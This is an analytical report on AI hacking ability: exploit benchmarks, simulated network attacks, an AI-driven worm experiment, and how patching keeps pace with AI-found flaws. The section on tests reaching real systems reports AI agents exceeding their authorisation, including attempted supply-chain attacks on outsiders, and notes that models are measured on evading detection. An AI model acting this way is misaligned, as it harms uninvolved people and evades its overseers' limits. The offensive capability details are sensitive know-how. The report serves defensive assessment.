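*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. This means somebody has already found the flaw and worked out how to reach it, and the model has to turn the malfunction into control. It gets one two-hour attempt.

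In their main test, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences, such as the random placement of a program's memory, which stops attackers from predicting where its code and data are. They then repeated only the tasks that a model had solved, with the defences on.

| | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, defences off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
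| Mythos Preview, defences on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, defences off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, defences on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| Opus 4.6, defences off | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Opus 4.6, defences on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most quoted result is the jump from 15 to 157 in one generation of Anthropic's models. The figure of 45, or 5% of the flaws, is a better guide to real systems because ordinary computers and phones have these defences on.

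Even so, 5% is probably too low an estimate of what Mythos Preview could do. The model was still solving new tasks when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, and some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The scoring is also strict. Mythos Preview gained control in 226 tasks, but Wang and colleagues did not count the 69 in which it used a different flaw from the one it was given, although a criminal would not care which flaw worked. GPT-5.5 gained control with a different flaw 90 times. In a few cases a model rejected the flaw it was given as useless and searched for another, so these uncounted attacks are some of the better evidence that models can both find and exploit flaws without direction.

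With the sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplied the patch and allowed three long attempts. Its flaws were also ones for which Google offers a bounty, whereas ExploitGym includes flaws found by automated testing that may be much less useful to an attacker. Neither percentage is therefore a definitive measure of the model's ability against V8.

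A low success rate for each flaw can still be enough for an attacker with many flaws to try. Suppose someone points GPT-5.5 at 50 kernel flaws with the defences on, and each attempt succeeds at the rate in the table, 8 in 193 or about 4%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.041)^50 ≈ 88%

At Mythos Preview's rate of 3 successes in 193 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 54%. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each in the main test, so 50 would cost roughly $1,700. The true chances are lower because real attempts are not independent, and one good defence can defeat all of them. Even so, a 4% success rate does not mean a target is safe.

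Anthropic ran its own models in both benchmarks, which is a reason for some caution. Lee and Brumley verified the ExploitBench transcripts. In ExploitGym, only a Claude model judged whether Anthropic's runs had used the right flaw. A human audit found that judge wrong on 2 of 58 runs, an error rate too low to produce a tenfold difference.

Schneier complained that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws, which these two benchmarks barely test. Cheng and colleagues report a third test that does. They gave models 12 smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money, and told them to find a flaw and steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Most of the gap came from a few contracts that other models could not exploit, so it is weak evidence that Mythos Preview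 is better. The test does show models finding and exploiting flaws in the same task, in software where a successful attack directly yields money.

### Newer models

These results are from May, and newer models have done better. In September, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 100% on ExploitBench. That test may have differed slightly from the one used in May, since the security company MindFort describes it as 20 serious V8 flaws across 13 Chrome releases.

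noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company's blog post, gives two less flattering scores. Astra managed 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. If the second figure covers all 898 flaws, it is about 380 successes, more than double Mythos Preview's. The gap between 100% and 39% has at least two possible causes. Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder because V8's defences keep improving. An attacker with an n-day is in the position of the second test, so 39% is the more useful number.

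Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra also found new, exploitable flaws (zero-days) in browsers and operating systems on its own.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, found that Astra averaged 100% on its exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model. But it found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had rated Astra as potentially "Critical", its top level of cyber risk, which it defines as the ability to write working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The two judgments are less contradictory than they look because people in the field use "hardened"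 for anything from a patched office network to the most heavily defended software in the world.

### Software without its source code

Both benchmarks provide the source code, but the makers of most commercial software keep theirs secret. Outsiders get only machine code, the instructions a processor runs. Specialists can use a decompiler to partly reconstruct readable code from it, but much of what the programmers wrote is lost.

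*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent called SLYP, which the researchers built and tested on Windows services that run with high privileges and accept requests from ordinary programs. They gave it a decompiler, a debugger for running and inspecting the target, a list of the points where requests come in, and a description of the type of flaw to look for. They compared it with the standard versions of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 64 functions known to be vulnerable.

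| | Vulnerable functions found, out of 64 | Cases with a confirmed crash |
|---|---|---|
| SLYP | 64 | 67.5% |
| Codex | 61 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 49 | 0% |
| Best conventional analysis tool | 35 at most | not tested |

SLYP, a specialised AI agent, has found 39 zero-days, 31 in Windows services and 8 in kernel drivers, the programs that control hardware. Microsoft has assigned 23 CVE entries and paid $203,000, an average of about $5,200 per flaw. AI can now find flaws even when the source code is secret, and in 2026 ordinary coding agents were nearly as good at spotting them as SLYP.

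The zeros in the last column are at least as important. The ordinary agents could read the code and identify the flaw, but they could not prove it by crashing the program until Lee and colleagues gave them SLYP's tools. With those tools, they were competitive. The ability to run the target and watch it fail accounted for most of the difference in results.

These results also don't demonstrate a takeover, because a crash confirms that the flaw is real but an attacker would still have to write the exploit. The Windows services take requests from programs already on the machine, so an intruder would have to get in some other way before using the flaws to gain more control.

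Bajaj and colleagues used AI agents on a wider range of targets, with ordinary models rather than Mythos Preview. They found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which now have CVE entries. One flaw, present since January 2022, went undetected through four years of continuous automated testing because it appeared only when two very different pieces of code in the same part of the kernel ran at almost the same time.

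They had more trouble exploiting that flaw. A kernel defence stopped the program before the exploit could work, and the agent failed for two days to get around it. Then a human expert saw that an unrelated part of the kernel could be used to delay the defence's trigger, and the agent completed the exploit. Google paid a $10,000 bounty. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that hard exploits on a hardened kernel still need an expert at the critical moments. They used Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 15 on ExploitGym, so their conclusion may not hold for Mythos Preview or Astra.

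They also examined XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, including the iPhone's. They found a flaw that Apple had shipped in September 2023 and fixed in March 2026, another in a driver whose source code Apple doesn't publish, and a third that an attacker can trigger over a network. To prove the third, the agent had to write a program that acted as the other machine in a complicated network exchange. They report that the same method also worked on decompiled firmware, the software built into devices.

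### Attacks on whole networks

An intruder who exploits one machine usually has to move through a network to reach anything valuable. Researchers test this ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks of many machines. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems inside eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. The best system, GPT-5.5, solved 31.7% of the tasks, and 46.3% when it had hints. Its results varied between runs, and it set off honeypots, which are decoys that alert defenders to an intruder.

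The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-known ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI warned that these networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not tell from the results whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

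AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected to last much longer than it did. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had beaten it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its network has three separately managed parts, and AISI did not deliberately leave any way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take administrative control of the research part. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

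GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A professional human team would cost far more than $168 for the same work.

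AISI tested the models under conditions that made the job easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally refuse or block this kind of work.
- The machines had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A Windows feature that protects stored login secrets was off for technical reasons.
- The software had only those patches that came out before September 2026.
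- A setup error let the models reach internal services from the start, so they never had to break in from outside.

The setup error is the most damaging of these because, in effect, the test began with an intruder already inside. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the error can't have made the range easy. Getting inside is also often the easier part of a real attack, since phishing and stolen passwords can get an attacker in.

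The lack of defenders is harder to dismiss. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, while Astra's scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose sharply. On that evidence, at least, hacking skill is improving much faster than stealth. In a typical run, a security team with night staff would have had 15 hours to spot Astra, but many organisations have nobody on duty at night.

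Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the newest models could "perhaps likely" break into some British company networks on their own. He adds that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that AISI's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

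AISI also tested several models on a real system, its own research platform, to look for configuration mistakes. For less than £150, one model found a five-step sequence that would let an ordinary user access other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### Safeguards and open models

AI companies restrict these abilities in the products they sell. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts at ExploitGym, 88% of them before the model had taken any action. That test used plain requests. In tests that use tricks to get around the safeguards, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still gets through, but an attack on a network takes hundreds of steps, and OpenAI monitors accounts that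 keep asking.

None of this restrains someone who runs an open-weight model, one its maker has published for anyone to download, because the user can remove its safeguards. The risk then depends mainly on how far these models trail the best commercial ones.

AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as commercial models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open-weight models are much cheaper to run. AISI and its American counterpart separately found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading American models.

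The lag may have shortened partly because models are improving faster, rather than because open-weight models have come closer in capability. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of hacking task that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five. A lag of six to ten months at the old pace is 0.75 to 1.25 doublings, and a lag of four to seven months at the new pace is about 0.8 to 1.4. By this measure, open-weight models are about as far behind in capability as they were, but defenders have less time to prepare before those models match today's leading ones.

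AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh assumes they will, with a lag of four to six months, and expects open-weight models to be as good at hacking as Astra during 2027.

The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. The true increase in attacks could be smaller, because victims and investigators may also have become better at recognising them.

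### A worm that adapts

Weaker models can do more than you would expect from their test scores. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, around a single open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. The worm examined each machine and devised an attack for it, whereas older worms carried a fixed set of exploits and could be stopped by patching those flaws.

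Guan and colleagues released the worm on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, which they had set up with weaknesses common in company networks. In 15 seven-day runs with no human involvement, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. It also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

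Guan and colleagues planted the weaknesses themselves, so the 61.8% spread doesn't show how far the worm would get on a well-kept network. They also gave the worm no ability to hide, and they have withheld the details of how it works. The experiment does weaken the idea that dangerous automated attacks need a top model, and therefore depend on a company that could shut them off, because the worm ran on the machines it had captured.

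### When tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, some of these tests reached beyond the test environment. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had authorised them to attack only a simulated network. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off their safeguards. AISI had not told them explicitly what they could use the internet for, which it considers a possible cause.

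GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people build into their own. A commentator in DataCentreNews UK points out that the agent did not break out of its test environment, and that the attack failed because a person noticed the bad code and rejected it. In its statement on Astra's risk level, OpenAI refers to a similar case that summer, the exploitation of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and says that Astra had no part in it.

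Better instructions might have prevented the AISI incident, but they are unlikely to be enough on their own. In later simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The incidents support part of the argument that AI could become the attacker. Nobody told the agents to target outsiders, but outsiders' software looked like a route to their goal, which is close to what Schneier predicted in 2021. The incidents give much less support to PauseAI's picture of a system that builds a virus because it wants to spread. These agents were pursuing a task that people had set, with their safeguards removed, and showed no sign of having any other goal. Guan's worm spread by itself, but only because its makers designed it to. A lasting attack that no human intended would need the initiative of the AISI agents, the persistence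 of the worm, and the ability to avoid notice, which remains the models' weakest skill.

A criminal can easily recreate the conditions behind the incident by turning off an open-weight model's safeguards and giving it internet access. A careless person could therefore cause an attack on people they never meant to target.

### Cars, aircraft and phones

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Zero Energy include no cars, aircraft or phones. How well their results apply to these devices depends on how much of the tested software a device runs and whether an attacker can get a copy to practise on.

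Phones are the closest match. Android is built on the Linux kernel and uses V8 to display web pages inside apps, so two of ExploitGym's three groups of flaws are in software that Android phones also use. Bajaj and colleagues' work on XNU is directly relevant to iPhones. But Wang and colleagues list the absence of iOS and Android as a limitation, because phone makers add defences that an attacker needs a chain of exploits to get through. With defences on, the best models of May exploited 3 and 8 of the 193 kernel flaws, and a kernel exploit would be only one of several steps in a phone attack.

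Cars run more software whose code outsiders have never seen, but the Windows study suggests that secret code is a modest obstacle. The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Every strong result in this field came from a setting where the model could try something, watch what happened and try again, often hundreds of times. When the ordinary coding agents on Windows lost that ability, their rate of confirmed crashes fell to zero. The computer that controls a car's brakes has its own chip and expects signals from sensors and other parts. To practise on it, an attacker has to buy the part and connect it up, or imitate it in software well enough that the exploit still works on the actual part.

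This protection has limits. An attacker can buy one part and use it to prepare attacks on every car of the same model. AI models can also simulate some of the missing environment, as the agent did when it imitated the other side of a network conversation with XNU. Some car software is shared across makers. Bajaj and colleagues mention a single Bluetooth package with serious flaws that is in 350 million cars.

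The same obstacle is greater for aircraft, because the parts are expensive and few people can get them. These results are therefore weakest as evidence about flight controls and strongest as evidence about the ordinary company networks that support aircraft and cars. Carmakers' servers exchange data and commands with cars on the road through a link called telematics. If an office network connects to those servers, an attacker who can take it over for $168 might be able to attack the cars without understanding how their brakes work.

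## Do fixes arrive before attacks?

The race between repair and attack ends at a different time for every machine, because some owners install patches much faster than others. For one machine, the exposure window is a subtraction:

exposure window = days the owner takes to install the patch − days attackers take to get a working exploit

The window is the number of days the owner takes to install a patch minus the number of days attackers take to get an exploit, both counted from the day the patch comes out. If attackers had an exploit before that day, the second number is negative and the window is longer. If the result is negative, the owner patched before attackers had an exploit, and the window is counted as zero.

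| Attackers have a working exploit | Window if the owner patches in 3 days | Window if the owner patches in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the patch | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days after the patch | 0 | 25 days |
| On the day of the patch | 3 days | 30 days |
| 4 days before the patch | 7 days | 34 days |

If attackers begin exploiting a flaw on the day its patch is released instead of 60 days later, an owner who takes 30 days to install the patch is exposed for 30 days, and one who takes 3 days is exposed for 3. A zero-day that attackers get four days before the patch adds only four days for either owner. For slow owners, then, much of the danger from AI comes from attackers exploiting public flaws sooner. If attackers keep a zero-day secret for a year, however, the owner's patching speed makes little difference.

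Attackers and defenders can both move quickly when a flaw affects ordinary servers. In December 2025 the makers of React, software behind many websites, disclosed a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a server. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that attacks began within hours, some of them from infrastructure associated with Chinese hacking groups. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed machines, found 77,664 vulnerable addresses on 5 December and 28,964 on 7 December, equivalent to halving about every 34 hours. In terms of Carlini and colleagues' profit formula, an attacker ready on the 7th could reach only 37% as many machines as one ready on the 5th.

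If the halving had continued, about 560 vulnerable addresses would have remained after ten days. The real number was probably higher, because the most attentive owners patch first. Some of the fall may also have come from owners taking servers offline or putting them behind a firewall.

### Do the flaws run out?

Exposure would matter less each year if defenders were close to finding every flaw. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for flaws when two teams search a program independently:

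estimated total = (flaws the first team found × flaws the second team found) / flaws both found

Suppose the first team finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about a quarter of all flaws. That puts the estimated total at 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. Together the teams have found 95, so about 105 remain. If only 5 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 600, with 495 still to find.

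The method estimates only the number of flaws that the teams' kind of search can find, so it badly underestimates the total when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 40 shallow flaws and 960 deep ones, and two teams each find 30 of the shallow ones and none of the deep ones. They would share 22 or 23 flaws, estimate a total of 40, and conclude that they had nearly finished.

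Mozilla searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 for version 148. Two versions later, a search with Mythos Preview led to the 271 fixes already mentioned, which Anthropic describes as over ten times more than the earlier search found. Two teams using models of Opus 4.6's ability could therefore have agreed closely with each other and still missed most of the flaws. If the next model finds far fewer, that would be the first good sign that Firefox is running out of them.

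Independent searches do overlap, though, especially when the searchers use similar tools. One example involves PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that could let an outsider take over a web server. *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*, on the Czech site Root.cz, traces the problem to a version from 2012. *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), on the Japanese site @IT, says the security company Calif reported a way to exploit it on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause on the same day.

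Anthropic has had similar collisions. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that the makers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The records listed 202 fixed flaws at the time. If all 18 are among them, someone else found about 9% of the fixed flaws first, within five months of Project Glasswing's launch. The sample is poor because it leaves out every unfixed flaw.

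Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find helps the defenders, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, only if the defenders fix what they find. If overlap is high and a defender leaves a known flaw unfixed for six months, an attacker with a similar tool has probably found it too.

### The repair queue at Project Glasswing

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and how many have reached each stage of repair. The models first identify possible flaws. Six outside security firms check some of these and report the real ones to the maintainers, the programmers who look after each project. Anthropic sends others directly to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because a maintainer has asked for them. Coopersmith (2026) sent the first figures to an open-source security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated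 vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% | |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched reports nearly tripled. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers working at the same pace would need nearly four years to clear the backlog. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that just reporting all the candidate flaws would take 2.4 years. Repeating the calculation with the pace since May gives 4.2 years, because candidates have accumulated faster than people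 can check them.

The age of the reports doesn't fully explain why so many are unpatched. Many are recent, and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days, but maintainers had had the May reports for at least 164 days by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws on the May list, 967 of its 1,596 reports, or 61%, would still be unpatched. By late August, Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, some because they were mistaken and some because they repeated known problems. If all of those were removed from the May list as well, more than half of the rest would still be unpatched.

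The figures have other faults that make the repair rate look worse than it is:

- In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company explains that it found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them in November. Three of its totals fell as a result. The May total probably includes duplicates too.
- Nobody outside Anthropic had checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, or 63%, before they went to maintainers. Some of them will be false alarms that need no patch.
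- Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the fix.

However, a vulnerability counts as "patched" once the maintainer releases a repair, whether or not anybody has installed it, so the share of machines protected is even lower.

The queue matters more if the flaws in it are serious. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He also cites the developer Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where only one of five findings from Mythos Preview was confirmed as a vulnerability. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's 94.2% figure includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend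 to fix. Reports of these bugs still take up maintainers' time.

Maintainers lack time. Several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because such an average can cover only patched flaws. Staffing can also be thin. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the foundation behind PHP has one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. @IT adds that since July PHP's security team has published 15 CVE entries and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

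Vulnerabilities are fixed much faster when a company owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, they used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 100 a day. Comparing this with the 3.2 a day for open-source code is unfair to volunteers, because many companies were working on their own programs and none had to wait for a stranger to accept the change. But the gap does suggest that patching is slowed mostly by a shortage of people and the need for permission, and that money could speed it up. Products built on open-source parts, which include most large programs, get fixes for those parts at the slower rate.

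### How many flaws attackers use

A long backlog of unfixed flaws does little harm if attackers ignore them. Google and VulnCheck both count exploited flaws, but their totals are far apart. Google's figures come from its Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). VulnCheck's come from Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026).

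| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–August 2026 | January–June 2026 |
| Exploited flaws | 141 | 495 |
| Per month | 18 | 83 |
| Growth | 67% above the monthly rate of 2025 | 10% above the previous six months |
| Exploited flaws as a share of disclosed ones | 0.23% | 1.4% |

Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count is larger partly because it gathers evidence from more places. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report that attackers were using a particular flaw. A third of VulnCheck's entries are in content management systems, the software that runs websites, and most of those are in WordPress add-ons. Companies that protect WordPress sites have become much better at registering such flaws, which raises the count whether or not attacks increase. VulnCheck also adds flaws from earlier years when it sees new evidence,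 whereas Google's percentage covers only flaws disclosed in 2026. Google doesn't claim that its count is complete either, and because its total is smaller, one busy group of attackers can affect it more.

The two totals therefore don't establish how many flaws attackers use, but both show that exploitation is rising, though more slowly than disclosure, and that attackers leave more than 98% of disclosed flaws alone. The last figure makes defenders' position look slightly better than it is, because the number of disclosures has grown for reasons unrelated to danger. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) notes that the Linux kernel alone accounts for about 5,000 entries in Google's data, and Google saw no zero-day attacks on any of them.

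The kind of flaw matters more than the total. According to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Google's monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. If the totals include the zero-days, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which accounts for 60% of the growth. Google suggests that attackers are using AI to read patches and published exploits. That would fit the rise in n-days, though the figures don't show why attackers chose one flaw over another.

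Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI isn't yet good enough to find important new flaws or that attackers are finding plenty and keeping them quiet. He thinks the second is less likely. Mythos Preview and Lee and colleagues' agent on Windows had both found real zero-days by then, so it seems more likely that criminals didn't have the best models or the tools to go with them. If so, the slow growth would be temporary. Zero-days did jump to 22 in August, but Google says monthly counts vary with campaigns and vendors' release schedules, so one month is weak evidence of a trend.

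Garrity is less alarmed, concluding that the powers of the newest models "have been overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that the effect so far is "real but modest". He checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI against VulnCheck's list. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. They had also exploited one of 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing.

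The count of 14 is weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws were also new, and attackers often need months to exploit a flaw. VulnCheck's median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of attacks was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. More importantly, the comparison tests whether flaws that defenders find with AI are unusually attractive to attackers. It doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers with other flaws, which is what most people are worried about.

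Google is more pessimistic about AI-found flaws. Half of those it identified lead to remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws, though Google accepts that this is largely because researchers point their agents at important software. Attackers exploited one of the AI-found flaws, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google calls such attacks an early indicator, not an established trend. Both companies have a commercial interest, as VulnCheck sells help with choosing which flaws to ignore and Google sells an automated defence against AI attacks.

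VulnCheck's data also give a rough idea of how much fast patching helps. Of the 495 flaws, 116 (about 23%) were under attack by the day their CVE entries came out, and roughly 200 were under attack within 31 days. If each patch came out with its CVE entry, an owner who took a month to install it would have fixed about two in five of the flaws after attacks had begun, and the rest before. Both counts end before the autumn's strongest models came out.

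### From patch to exploit

Attackers can work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes, an assumption built into ExploitBench's design. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* compares this to playing spot the difference between the old and new versions of a program.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, describes people using AI to develop exploits faster. A North Korean group, for example, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. In September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quoted Google as having "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". By November, Google had observed one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*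 (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which ran on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The system compared popular web programs before and after their patches to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it. It used several commercial models and some running on the operator's own machines.

The server also held stolen data, so some break-ins had succeeded, though Google has not said how many of them the system made without help. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the victims suggest an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites, which are easier targets than a phone or a car. Google finds that such tools still handle simple flaws and leave obvious traces. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, Google's announcement, leads into an advertisement for its defensive product, and the title overstates the evidence from one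 server.

IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports that a probably AI-assisted campaign was attacking hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, four days after the flaws became known. If an exploit appears after four days, an owner who takes 30 days to patch is exposed for 26 days, as shown in the table at the start.

AI also produces exploits that don't work. After the PHP patch, hundreds of these appeared online, and researchers had to check each one. Such exploits waste the time of defenders and of criminals who download them.

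### A zero-day that criminals built with AI

Google also announced in May that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believes they developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. It let attackers skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many targets. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

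Google's evidence is the exploit's code, which was full of tutorial-style explanations, followed a textbook layout, and included a severity score that the AI had made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in reasoning, since the programmer had written in an exception that contradicted the rule. Conventional tools look for crashes and miss mistakes like this, while language models can compare what code does with what its author meant. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

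The flaw also worked only with a valid username and password. It would have made stolen passwords more useful to attackers, which fits Verizon's description of attackers combining flaws with credentials. So the first known case was a real zero-day, but it was far from a takeover of a well-defended system.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, are the best test so far of how the whole sequence works under pressure. The times in the table are in UTC and come mostly from *PHP2Shell*, a reconstruction by the security company Fastly. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) gives Amazon's account of the early attack.

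| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices signs of the problem |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI identify the cause of a takeover flaw |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread on social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after the flaws |
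| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases software containing the fix, over six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch, a day earlier than planned |
| 23 October | The scanning company Censys still counts 34.4 million vulnerable installations |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities |

The patch came 71 days after the August report, within the usual 90. The real failure was the two-year delay before that. @IT reports that when the developer noticed the problem, nobody had shown how to attack through it, and every proposed repair risked breaking existing programs. The team tried to reach a consensus and stalled. The PHP Foundation has since called this a structural failure and plans to settle such disputes by majority vote. AI showed that a known nuisance was dangerous, and the team then prioritized the repair.

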